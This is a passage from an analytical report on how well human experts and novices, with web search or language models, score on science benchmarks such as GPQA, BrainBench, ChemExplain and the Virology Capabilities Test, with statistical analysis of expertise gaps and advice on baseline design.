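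Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They kept 171 after excluding people who failed the attention checks, never moved the rating sliders or admitted to cheating, which included using outside resources. The remaining participants had worked in neuroscience for ten years on average, and most were doctoral students, postdocs or academic staff. Each person judged nine abstracts and, after each choice, rated their own expertise on a slider from "not at all" to "very much so". The team excluded any answer where the participant recognised the study.

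The main results come from 1,011 answers on the 200 abstracts that neuroscientists had altered by hand, or about five answers per abstract. People chose the real version 63.4% of the time, rising to 66.2% among answers in the top 20% of self-rated expertise for the item. After the correction for guessing, these scores become 0.27 and 0.32.

The 63.4% includes the top fifth, so the fairer comparison is with everyone else, who must have scored about 62.7%, a gap of 3.5 points. The top fifth is only about 200 answers, and the margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 7 points. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage and with one of 10 or 11 points. Even 11 points is only 0.22 after correction, less than a third of Expert A's 0.69.

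One explanation is that specialty matters less for predicting results than for knowing facts. Specialists can't recall the result of a study they haven't read, and although they know what earlier studies found, teams often run a new study because those findings left the question open. Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting results in neuroscience draws on many noisy signals from across the subfields. If so, deep knowledge of one subfield adds only a little to what any experienced neuroscientist already knows.

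Unpredictable results alone can't explain the small gap, because the language models in the same study averaged 81.4%. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so the background and methods must contain useful clues about which results are real. Specialists could have used those clues to score well above 66%, but the people who rated themselves most expert apparently made little more use of them than anyone else.

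The other explanation is that the ratings were too coarse to identify the specialists. A cautious professor might set the slider at 60 for a topic she has studied for years, while a confident doctoral student sets it at 80 after one seminar. The meaning of "the top 20% for that item" is also not quite clear. If the team ranked answers separately for each abstract, the top fifth of five answers is one person. On an obscure topic, all five people could work on something else, including the one ranked highest.

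Mislabeling specialists and non-specialists shrinks the measured gap between them. If half of the top group and a quarter of the others were true specialists, the observed gap would be a quarter of the real one, so 3.5 points would mean a real gap of 14. For mislabeling alone to shrink a gap as large as Expert A's to what BrainBench found, the labels would have to be almost worthless, with only about 10 percentage points more specialists in the top group than in the rest. People in the study judged themselves better than that, or at least their confidence ratings rose with their accuracy. The nature of the task therefore probably explains more of the difference between the two gaps than mislabeling does, though both must play some part, and Expert A's gap may itself be too large.

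BrainBench has one clear advantage over ChemExplain. Participants learned which answers were right only after finishing all the abstracts, so finding out that they had got one wrong couldn't lead them to call its topic unfamiliar.

The neuroscience results are also a reason to be cautious about using GPT-5.4 to measure how hard the chemistry questions were. The correlation between an abstract's difficulty for a model and its difficulty for the neuroscientists was only 0.15 on average, while the correlation between models was 0.75. Each abstract had about five human answers, so the measure of human difficulty is noisy and the true correlation is surely higher, but different things may well be hard for models and for people.

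### Specialists who score 22% on their own topics

Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory virology, seem to contradict Expert A's 94.1%. The test's makers at SecureBio matched questions to people much more closely than GPQA's did. Virologists said which areas they knew best, and each then answered questions tailored to those areas. They averaged 22.1% with internet access, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

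Much of the difference is due to scoring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the recommended format, which has four to ten statements per question and the same all-or-nothing marking as the biology study with novices. If the test had the same number of questions of each length, random guessing would score about 1.8%.

Correcting 22.1% for that chance level gives about 0.21, slightly lower than Expert A's 0.23 outside his area. Partial knowledge raises a score on four-option questions but usually earns no credit under exact matching, so this difference does not show that virologists know less about their own specialties than he knows about polymers.

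It is more useful to ask how accurate a virologist must be on single statements to score 22.1%. If she judges each statement correctly with probability q, and her errors are independent, she gets a question with n statements right with probability qⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.221 gives the following:

| Statements in the question | Accuracy on each statement |
|---|---|
| 4 | 69% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 10 | 86% |

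A virologist who is right about four statements in five could therefore get fewer than one question in four completely right. If her errors cluster, because she knows some questions perfectly and guesses at the others, she could get the same score while being right about fewer statements. In the extreme case, she knows a little over a fifth of the questions and tosses a coin for each statement in the rest, which would make her right on about 61% of statements. The true figure is probably between 61% and 80%, and a grader at either level would make a lot of mistakes.

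Images probably don't explain the low score. About two-thirds of the 322 questions include one, but the experts did no better on the text-only questions, scoring 21.1% according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

The answer key is a more plausible cause. SecureBio describes each answer as the consensus of a few virologists, and concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. Under exact matching, an answer is correct only if it agrees with the key on every statement. A competent virologist who had good reason to disagree with the key on just 5% of statements would therefore be marked wrong on about 30% of the seven-statement questions. SecureBio also noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and took them as a sign that expert answers may stop being a reliable standard.

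But the answer key can't fully explain the virologists' low scores. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 matched the key on 43.8% of the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. SecureBio thinks the model had absorbed the consensus from its training data. Even if that's right, a consensus existed, and most specialists missed it in areas they considered their strongest.

The matching may also have been looser than it sounds. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's post remembers asking several colleagues for advice on an experiment during a PhD, because each had spent two to twenty years on variations of one technique. Two people who both list that technique as a strength can have worked on different variations. Reviewers had also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so the easy part of each specialty was missing.

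The virology test shows only that a close match between person and topic does not guarantee a high score. It does not measure an expertise gap, because no virologists answered questions outside the areas they had declared. If they had, they might have scored 20% or 5% on those questions.

### Claims too narrow for a colleague

The SFBench specialists' claims were often too narrow for a colleague from the same branch to judge, which suggests why a match by subfield may not be close enough. Costello and colleagues chose four branches: lithium-ion batteries, lightweight aerospace alloys, thin-film semiconductors and A15 superconductors, a family with a particular crystal structure. These branches are already much narrower than "organic chemistry".

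One of the final 197 claims states that researchers have made alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum that have the A15 structure and superconduct at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin. The author rated it extremely unlikely. Iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at that temperature, and magnetic fluctuations break up the electron pairs that carry the current in this kind of superconductor. An alloy specialist might correctly decide that the alloys can be made but never think about the magnetism. A semiconductor physicist may remember that magnetism harms superconductors but not know how much iron is too much.

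Costello and colleagues had the same problem when they used a language model to suggest draft claims. The specialists found the suggestions hard to evaluate, and using them slowed the writing down. The team then wrote a technical biography of each specialist and limited the model to claims that fitted it. The specialists found those drafts much easier to understand and modify. Because the biographies described individual people, they matched claims to specialists more closely than the four area labels could.

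Costello and colleagues also say that human experts are often very accurate on narrow topics and only moderately accurate outside them. That fits Expert A's scores well, but it is a general remark, not a measurement. The specialists' agreement on the SFBench claims isn't conclusive either, because the team had discouraged the narrowest claims.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies with human scores differ in the task, in how they identified specialists and in whether they had anyone to compare them with:

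| Test | Whose answers count as close to the question | Their score | Comparison | Difference after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemExplain | One chemist, on questions he marked as his own area | 94.1% | The same chemist on other questions, 42.3% | 0.69 |
| BrainBench | The top fifth by self-rated expertise on the item | 66.2% | Everyone who answered, 63.4% | 0.06 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists, on their declared areas | 22.1% | None | Not measured |

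Specialists have the biggest advantage when their field already knows the answer and they have seen something similar before. ChemExplain's questions meet these conditions because each is based on a published explanation. BrainBench's questions are about results that no participant should have seen. The virology questions also have known answers, but those answers come from practical experience that varies between laboratories, and the scoring penalizes every mistake.

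A grader's subfield probably matters a lot when checking whether an AI system has explained a known reaction correctly, a task close to ChemExplain. A specialist may have much less of an edge over other researchers in the field when judging whether the system's proposed experiment will work, which is closer to BrainBench.

Expert A's gap is also larger than the 31-point gap between fields on GPQA, even though another subfield of chemistry is surely closer to his work than physics is. His gap is larger because he scored 94.1% inside his subfield, while GPQA's scientists scored only 65% inside their field. As expected, he also scored higher outside his subfield (42.3%) than they did outside their field (34%), though the questions were different.

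Those two insider scores measure different things. GPQA matched its experts by field, so the closest equivalent to their 65% in ChemExplain is the 73.3% that eight chemists averaged on mixed chemistry topics. If GPQA's experts varied as much as Expert A did, the 65% combines much higher scores near their own work with much lower ones further away. Reading it as the accuracy of "an expert" would then underrate a well-matched specialist and overrate a chemist who works on something else.

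How often this happens depends on whether Expert A is typical, which ChemExplain's design makes fairly easy to check. All eight chemists have already answered the same 600 questions, giving 4,800 answers. Someone who had not seen their scores could compare each question with each chemist's publications and label it as inside or outside that person's area. This would measure the gap for eight chemists instead of one, and no chemist could claim a question was outside their area after getting it wrong.

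## What web search adds for people without the training

In GPQA, trained scientists answering questions outside their specialty scored only 34% with full web access, even though they presumably knew how to read a research paper. The best evidence on how well people without that training do with search comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared novices using ordinary web search with novices using language models on eight sets of biology tasks.

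### What search can and cannot supply

A search engine can find facts, definitions and formulas for someone who knows what to ask for. The palladium chemist can easily answer the dysprosium question if she searches for the ion by name, because published tables list its magnetic moment. If she searches for how to calculate a magnetic moment, she will probably find the undergraduate rule and get the wrong answer. The rule works for many metals, and a page that teaches it may not mention dysprosium, so she would see no reason to look for an exception.

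She might also find a correct answer to a different question. If the question asks for a dysprosium magnet's magnetic moment at room temperature, a paper may give a much smaller value because its authors measured it near absolute zero. A specialist would check the temperature first, but a novice who sees a number for the right element in a respectable journal might well accept it.

Search helps even less when the answer depends on which of several true facts matters most. For the ChemExplain question about the excited state that flips its spin, a search could find both the rule about carbonyl groups and the rule about heavy atoms, but a reader couldn't tell from either rule which effect is stronger in that molecule.

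Internet-only novices reported similar trouble in the notes that Zhang and colleagues collected. One found the sources too complex to understand, so they worked backwards from the answer options and tried to eliminate them. Another had no background and began by sifting through papers. On a coding task, one person watched a whole video course to understand a single algorithm.

For some tasks, finding the right source may be a bigger obstacle than reading it. In one long virology task, the team gave every participant the key research paper and up to two hours to study it. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with language models scored 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. This task was the only one of the eight sets on which the models gave no advantage. But only about 15 people did it, all had technical backgrounds, and the team accidentally left out part of the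 instructions.

### How well novices did with search alone

The ten people who answered the fixed question sets mostly had degrees in subjects such as film, English and communications. A few were closer to science: one was studying for a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience, and one participant's notes refer to past laboratory work. Each person alternated between the two conditions from task to task, so the comparison is not affected by differences in ability between groups. The 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did the coding and other long tasks, usually one each, and stayed in a single condition.

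On the multiple-answer sets, novices had up to 90 minutes per question and recorded their best guess and confidence every 30 minutes. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Neither the experts nor the internet-only novices could use language models.

The team had expert scores for four sets. The text of the paper gives these figures for three of them:

| Question set | Novices, internet only | Experts | Novices with language models |
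|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Shown only in a chart | 32.5% | 25.3% |

According to the paper, assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets. They lost on molecular biology, so they must have won on the fourth set, which the text does not identify.

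The internet-only scores are low partly because of the all-or-nothing marking. For seven-statement questions, the calculation that gave virologists about 81% on single statements gives these novices about 65%. On the pathogen test, it gives 72% for novices and 85% for experts. Grading one claim at a time is more like judging single statements, so the 5.1% score probably understates the novices' ability. They were still much closer to chance than the experts were, despite having at least three times as long.

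These scores measure how well novices do with search, but nobody answered the questions without it, so they can't show how much search adds. GPQA has the same problem. The closest evidence is that internet-only scores stayed largely flat between the 30-minute checkpoints. Any benefit from search seems to have come early, and another hour of searching added very little.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. The virology sample had 60 questions and the team lists two participants per question, so 5.1% is between three and six right answers, depending on whether the team means two people in each condition or two in total. The experts' 22.2% is almost identical to SecureBio's published score for virologists on questions tailored to them, so it probably comes from the same people. If so, the novices and experts answered different selections of questions. Neither problem is likely to explain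 a fourfold difference between the two groups.

### What language models added

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval belongs to an odds ratio, so the 4.16 really multiplies the odds of a right answer:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. This agrees with the paper's other summary, that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and means that assisted novices were about three and a half times as accurate. The difference between multiplying odds and multiplying accuracy matters more on easier tests. With the same odds ratio, someone who starts at 50% would rise to 81%, while multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give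 an impossible 208%.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology set, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, models alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for assisted novices. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, also reports that the best model alone often beat people who were using models.

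Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, was an exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, and the best model scored 21.1%. But the team used only 18 of its questions, with one person on each, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers. Some of the questions were also online in full. This result is therefore not good evidence that novices improve on a model's answers.

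The results above concern questions on a screen. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks doing practical laboratory work, either with language models or with only the internet. The language-model group finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner on average, with a margin of error from one to eleven days. According to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of the two studies, only about 5% of either group completed the whole workflow, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The YouTube ratings suggest that some of what novices lack is easier to learn from video than from text.

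The laboratory result includes some evidence that the models helped. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, says that the assisted group did better at 16 of 17 steps. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's ability and people's skill at using it; for example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Both studies used models from mid-2025. Newer models would probably raise the assisted scores, while the scores with search alone should change much less.

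### Judging the model or repeating it

Hiring a novice as a grader and giving her a language model would save the expert's fee, but it would work only if she could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Her score on the questions is surprisingly bad evidence of this, even if she beat an expert with assistance.

Suppose the model is right on a share a of questions. The novice keeps a share s of its right answers, which is her sensitivity, and rejects a share t of its wrong ones, which is her specificity. After rejecting a wrong answer, she finds the right one herself with probability r. Ignoring the few right answers that she rejects and then finds again, her score is

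a·s + (1 − a)·t·r

On the pathogen test, the average model scored 41.1% and novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, so take a = 0.41 and r = 0.10. A novice who copies every answer (s = 1, t = 0) scores 41%. One who keeps 90% of the right answers and catches 70% of the wrong ones also scores 41%, even though she would be a fairly useful grader and the copier would be useless. Even a novice with perfect judgement would score only 47%, because she could rarely replace the wrong answers she caught with right ones. The assisted novices actually scored 41.3%, which is consistent with anything from pure copying to decent judgement.

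On molecular biology, the novices clearly didn't just copy the best model's answers, since that would have roughly doubled their score. They may have used weaker models, asked poor questions or overruled good answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That makes sense when the model is more likely to be right than the person, but a grader has to be able to reject a model's answer.

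A language model sorted the novices' notes by behaviour. About 83% of assisted participants had tried to verify a model's output, though this includes anyone who checked a single answer in two months. 81% had asked a model directly for an answer, and only 17% had ever corrected a serious flaw. These percentages fit counts out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the team may have counted people once per question set.

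When Claude and Gemini contradicted each other, one participant did outside research to settle the question. Another did not feel stuck because the models generally gave similar answers. Both used agreement between models as a sign that an answer was right, which is reasonable if the models make different mistakes.

Checking answers against an AI assistant is a poor way to grade a similar model. A novice might accept an answer only when her assistant gives the same one. If the assistant is the model under test and always gives the same answers, she accepts everything, so her specificity is zero. On the pathogen test, 59% of the answers she accepted would be wrong. If the assistant is equally accurate but its errors are unrelated to the tested model's, she rejects nearly all the wrong answers, but also 59% of the right ones.

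Real models are somewhere in between, possibly closer to the bad case. In Luo and colleagues' neuroscience test, the same abstracts tended to be difficult for different models. Each question had only two options, so any two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

An employer who kept only the verdicts a novice was sure of would still keep many wrong ones. When assisted participants said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for fully confident internet-only novices. To find out whether a novice can grade, somebody has to show her right and wrong answers from the model and count how many of each she accepts.

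### "Web access" no longer means one thing

When GPQA's outsiders searched the web in 2023, a researcher could allow web search, forbid AI assistants and expect people to understand the difference. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, machine-written summaries that appear by default above the other results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users. A participant who obeys a ban on chatbots can now get a language model's answer just by typing the question into Google.

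Google searches often return an AI Overview. In an audit for *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers typed 500 ordinary Reddit post titles into Google by hand, and 57% produced one. The rate for graduate science questions could be higher or lower, but a participant usually searches several times per question and so has several chances to see an overview.

People also seem to stop at the summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 US web users for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. Paid test-takers with 90 minutes would surely click more often, but those who read only the summary are using a language model, even if everyone involved calls it web search.

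Zhang and colleagues had to exclude these summaries, and did so by having internet-only novices use the "Web" tab in Google, which shows plain links. Suppose they had not. If 57% of answers had come from people who saw a summary and did as well as the assisted novices, the internet-only score on the virology test would have been

0.43 × 5.1 + 0.57 × 27.7 ≈ 18%

The gap between novices and experts would have shrunk from 17 points to 4. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a short summary is less useful than a long conversation with several models. But the baseline is so low that even if only a tenth of answers had benefited this much, the score would have risen by nearly half, from 5.1% to 7.4%.

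What participants see when they search the web also depends on where and when a study is run. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes that AI Overviews became part of default search in the United States first, and began to in the European Union only in early 2025. Two teams running the same test in late 2024, one in Boston and one in Berlin, could therefore have given their participants different search tools even though their instructions were identical.

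### Specifying the tools for a new baseline

In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask for a description of the resources people had, and give "internet access" as an example. That phrase is now too vague, so a report should name the search engine, the country, the dates and which AI features were on or off.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same access to external tools. That is sensible for comparing the two, but if the aim is to learn what people can do without AI, a search page that includes a model's answer defeats the purpose. A better design would have several conditions, each adding one thing:

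| Condition | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| No tools | |
| Search with AI features off | What search adds |
| Search as it normally appears | What the AI answers on the page add |
| Search plus named language models | What extended use of a model adds |

The first condition takes almost no extra work, because each participant can record one answer before opening the browser and another after searching. This would have supplied the number missing from both GPQA and the biology study. For the last condition, the team should save the model's first answer as well as the participant's final one, so that it can count how often people kept right answers and rejected wrong ones.

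Telling people not to use AI features is not enough to keep AI out of their searches. The Web tab works only if people remember to use it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that participants used language models outside their platform. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes stricter controls. The researchers disabled the AI components of Google search in the browser, blocked the major AI sites and told participants not to look for others. They acknowledged that this differs from how students normally search.

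A researcher should then check that the arrangement works. Before the study starts, they can search for a sample of the questions on a participant's computer and note whether an AI answer appears or whether the question turns up online with its solution. The check is worth repeating during data collection, since search pages can change without notice. Browser histories, which the laboratory trial recorded, can reveal a visit to a chatbot but may not show whether an AI summary appeared above the search results. Screen recordings would show that. Experts need the same checks, because a virologist who reads an AI summary has also had help from a model.

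The right baseline for choosing graders depends on how they will work. If they will use an ordinary browser, a baseline measured with AI features on is more realistic than one with them off, but part of the score then comes from a language model, possibly one closely related to the model they will grade.

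## Whether the gap differs between physics, chemistry and biology

The independent accounts of GPQA cited so far don't show whether the gap differs by field, because they give only pooled scores of 65% for experts and 34% for outsiders. A breakdown of GPQA's scores by field should settle the question, since experts and outsiders answered questions from all three fields under the same rules. If outsiders lose more accuracy in chemistry than in physics, an evaluator could be stricter about who grades chemistry answers than about who grades physics answers.

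The closest evidence is a remark in the unsigned summary on Read the Docs that chemistry questions were especially hard for non-experts, while experts' accuracy on them stayed high. That would make the gap widest in chemistry. The remark includes no numbers, so chemistry's gap could be 3 or 20 points wider than the others, and on a test of GPQA's size a 3-point difference could be chance.

### Why a model's scores can't replace people's

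OpenAI did give scores by field for its own models when it announced o1 in September 2024. These are percentages on Diamond, with one attempt per question:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 40.2 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 69.2 | 64.7 | 92.8 |

A model's scores can't show how much accuracy a person loses outside their own field, because the same model answers every question and has no specialty. Higher model scores in physics than in chemistry therefore don't establish that physics is easier for scientists from other fields.

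Model scores are not a reliable guide to which questions are hard. GPT-4o did slightly better in biology than in physics, while o1 did far better in physics than in biology. Both answered the same questions, so the change in order came from the models. o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics and only 8 in biology, perhaps because its training in long reasoning helps most with calculations. If the remark about GPQA's chemistry questions is right, o1's scores would also mislead anyone using them to estimate specialists' accuracy, since chemistry was o1's worst field and the specialists did well there.

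Newer models' scores are no more helpful for comparing the fields. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, so it missed only about seven questions across physics, chemistry and biology.

We can also work out from OpenAI's table how many questions each field has. Scored on their most common answer in 64 attempts at each question, three models got 63.2%, 68.4% and 73.7% in biology, which is 12, 13 and 14 right out of 19. The same method gives 93 chemistry questions and 86 physics questions, and the three numbers add up to exactly 198. One biology question is therefore worth more than 5 points, and o1 scored only 4.5 points higher in biology than in chemistry.

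### How large a difference would have to be

Suppose that one expert and one outsider answer each question in a field with n questions, and that their accuracies are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the gap is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With accuracies of 65% and 34%, the standard error of the gap is about 6.7 points for a field of 100 questions and 4.8 points for a field of 200. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 8.2 points. The 95% interval on that difference is therefore about ±16 points, so chance alone could explain a gap of 31 points in one field and 45 in the other.

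The comparison would be less precise on Diamond. If accuracies were the same, the interval would be about ±20 points for chemistry against physics and ±33 for biology against either. A study of Diamond could therefore find no gap in biology and still not show that biology differs from physics.

An observed difference of 16 points is only just large enough to be statistically significant. If the real difference were 16 points, a study with 100 questions in one field and 200 in another would miss it half the time. The real difference would have to be about 23 points for the study to detect it four times in five. Detecting a real difference of 10 points that often would take roughly 700 questions in each field, which is more than GPQA's writers produced for all three fields combined. With three pairs of fields to compare, at least one pair will show a statistically significant difference about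 one time in eight even if no real differences exist.

Extra answers to each question narrow the interval less than extra questions do. GPQA had three outsiders per question, which would narrow the interval from ±16 to about ±13 if their answers were independent. Even with unlimited outsiders, the interval would stay above ±11, because each question would still have only one expert answer.

All of these figures assume that every answer comes from a different person. In practice, one validator answers many questions, and if she is unusually good or careless, she moves all of those answers together. If each person answers m questions and any two of her answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

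1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 questions per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1.95, and the interval widens from ±16 to about ±22 points. Question writers have a similar effect, since someone who likes obscure reactions may write ten questions that outsiders all fail. If each writer contributes ten questions, with the same correlation, the variance grows by another 0.45 of its original size, and the interval reaches ±25 points. Some of the writers' effect cancels out, because confusing questions lower the experts' score as well as the outsiders'.

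It also matters whether the same people answer as both experts and outsiders. A very able physicist who answers both physics and chemistry questions widens the gap in physics and narrows it in chemistry, and both effects push the comparison between the two fields in the same direction. A team with the raw data can allow for all of this by resampling people and question writers instead of single answers. A reader who has only the percentages should treat ±16 as the best case.

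### Specialists predicting experiments in three fields

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports human accuracy in all three fields, but on a different kind of task. The questions involved predicting the results of 405 experiments from papers that appeared after March 2025. Some questions had three or four options, some required a number within an accepted range, and some required a written prediction.

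A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields. Each person answered first from the description of the experiment, and then again after reading background facts that other experts had compiled:

| Field | Without background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 26.00% (26 of 100) | 27.00% (27 of 100) |
| Biology | 23.15% (47 of 203) | 23.65% (48 of 203) |
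| Chemistry | 8.82% (9 of 102) | 9.80% (10 of 102) |
| All | 20.25% (82 of 405) | 20.99% (85 of 405) |

The counts are the whole numbers that reproduce the percentages, so apparently one person answered each question. The background facts helped little, with a net gain of one right answer in each field. Either the specialists already knew the facts, or the facts did not determine the result.

The test can't be used to measure the expertise gap in any field, because nobody answered questions outside their own field. In-domain accuracy was 17 points lower in chemistry than in physics, with a margin of about 10 points, and 14 points lower than in biology, with a margin of about 8. Physics and biology were too close to separate.

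Those margins are again calculated as if a different person gave each answer. The percentages that Sehwag and colleagues give for the group's degrees and specialties fit 39 people: 19 in biology, 13 in chemistry and 7 in physics. If they all kept to their own fields, each physicist answered about 14 questions. The difference between chemistry and physics would no longer be statistically clear if answers by the same person had a correlation above 0.16. That would require the physicists' individual accuracies to have a standard deviation of about 18 points around an average of 26%. This is a large spread, so the specialists probably did find the chemistry questions harder.

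The people tested seem to have noticed the difference between fields. When they rated how feasible it was to predict a result without running the experiment, on a five-point scale, the average was 2.52 in chemistry, 2.92 in biology and 3.05 in physics. These ratings are somewhat reliable, because across the whole test people correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible.

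Chemistry's lower score doesn't show that chemists know less about chemistry than physicists know about physics, partly because scores depend on question format. People got 26.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, roughly what blind guessing would achieve, but only 8.9% of the numerical ones, so a field with more numerical questions would have a lower score. Format can't explain the whole gap, though. For format alone to bring chemistry down to 8.8%, nearly all of its 102 questions would have to be numerical, and the entire test has only 112 numerical questions.

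Another reason is that the matching was looser than it sounds. Sehwag and colleagues say that people answered questions within their area of active research, but the backgrounds they list for organic chemistry include zoology and digital technologies applied to education, and those for quantum and atomic physics also include zoology. Some of the answers counted as in-domain may therefore have come from out-of-domain scientists, which would lower chemistry's score if it happened more often in chemistry.

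The human specialists were right about three times as often in physics as in chemistry, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same in all three fields on the same questions: 26.1% in chemistry, 26.0% in physics and 24.5% in biology. Its scores alone would make the fields look equally hard, which is another reason not to use models in place of people.

The low scores would also make a gap on this test hard to interpret. Even if outsiders got every question wrong, the gap would be at most 9 points in chemistry, compared with 26 in physics. Chemistry might then look like the field where a specialist matters least, only because its specialists were rarely right. A fair comparison of fields needs questions on which specialists in each field do about equally well.

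### What else could make the fields differ

If a large study found a gap of 45 points in chemistry and 25 in physics, something other than the fields themselves could still explain the difference. Each possible cause would need its own check.

The mix of subfields in each test probably matters most. Biology in GPQA means molecular biology and genetics, according to the Read the Docs summary, while in SciPredict it covers 14 subfields, including ecology and animal behaviour, so "biology" results from the two tests would describe quite different sciences. The fields also overlap. SciPredict's tally lists 17 materials chemistry questions under both physics and chemistry, and 8 biochemistry questions under both chemistry and biology.

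Human scores can vary a good deal between subfields. In *PhysElite* (2026), a set of physics problems at the level of the international Olympiad, students solved 57.3% of the optics problems but only 42.3% of those on electromagnetism. The mix of topics in a physics test could therefore change the same students' scores by up to 15 points. The students had no specialties, so this result concerns the difficulty of the questions, not the expertise gap. The mix matters less in some tests. Chen and colleagues' eight chemists averaged between 71.0% and 75.9% on ChemExplain's three kinds of question (mechanisms, molecular design and reaction conditions).

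The remedy is to measure the gap in each subfield and average the results with fixed weights, but this takes many questions. With 15 questions in a subfield and one answer per question from each group, the interval on that subfield's gap is about ±34 points.

A field's gap may also depend on whether its questions need recall or calculation. An outsider with good mathematics can sometimes calculate an answer in a field she has never studied, but she has to know which enzyme cuts a particular sequence. Some physics questions also depend on recall. SciPredict, for example, asked for a statistic describing how the number of protons varies between collisions of gold nuclei. One participant answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, largely because an earlier run of the same experiment had found about 0.4. A physicist who had not read that literature would have had little to calculate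 from.

A study could separate recall from calculation by labeling each question before anyone answers it, then comparing the gap on calculation questions in physics with the gap on calculation questions in chemistry. If the gaps match, the type of question matters rather than the field. The study could also give outsiders the facts they need. SciPredict's specialists gained almost nothing from background facts, but outsiders have more to learn from them. If the facts closed most of the gap in one field but little of it in another, outsiders in the first field mainly lacked knowledge.

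The size of the gap depends partly on which outsiders are tested, because some fields share more mathematics than others. Physicists and physical chemists both learn quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, while many biologists learn little of either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists score 65% on chemistry questions, physicists 45% and biologists 27%. The gap in chemistry is then 20 points if all the outsiders are physicists and 38 points if they are all biologists. Two studies that used the same questions could therefore differ by 18 points just because they recruited different outsiders.

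A single score for "non-experts" hides any differences between fields. A study can reveal them by having physicists, chemists and biologists all answer questions from all three fields, and reporting the nine scores separately. If shared mathematics explains the differences, physicists should do better than biologists on chemistry, mainly on the questions that need calculation. If one group of recruits is more able or more motivated, it should do better in every field, including its own. The nine scores would also be more useful to an evaluator, who usually has to choose between particular people.

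Ease of searching could also affect the gap. Typing a gene's name into a search engine is much easier than searching for a drawing of a reaction, so outsiders might close more of the gap in biology. But GPQA's question writers were trying to defeat search, so in an easily searched field they may have had to choose more obscure facts, which would lower the specialists' scores too. Recording outsiders' answers before and after they search would show how much they gain in each field.

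Errors in the answer key are a weaker explanation, because even a large difference in error rates between fields would produce only a modest difference in their measured gaps. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and experts and outsiders match the wrong keys equally often, the measured gap is 1 − e times the gap on questions with correct keys. With a true gap of 35 points in both fields, and wrong keys on 2% of physics questions and 12% of chemistry questions, the measured gaps would be about 34 and 31 points. If experts never matched the wrong keys and outsiders matched a quarter of them, the gaps would be about 34 and 28 points.

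Error rates could still vary widely, because specialists are not always reliable judges of their own subjects. *DeepFact* (2026), which studies how to check the claims in AI-written research reports, had PhD-level specialists check reports on questions they had proposed themselves. They labelled only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Their subjects included public health and control theory, so the result does not show how reliable a physics or chemistry key is, and claims in a long report may be harder to check than an exam answer. Chen and colleagues found that the ChemExplain key matched the consensus of chemists who had not seen the source papers, so it looks much more reliable. Comparing fields would require the same check in physics and biology, with specialists who had no part in writing the questions.

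One study could test most of these explanations, but it would be expensive. GPQA cost about $220 for each of its 546 questions. At that rate, 700 questions in each of three fields would cost about $460,000, before any allowance for people who answer many questions. A study with 150 questions per field would cost about $100,000 and have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 22 points. An evaluator deciding whether to hire different kinds of graders for different fields may only care about differences of that size.

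## Deciding how closely a grader must match the question

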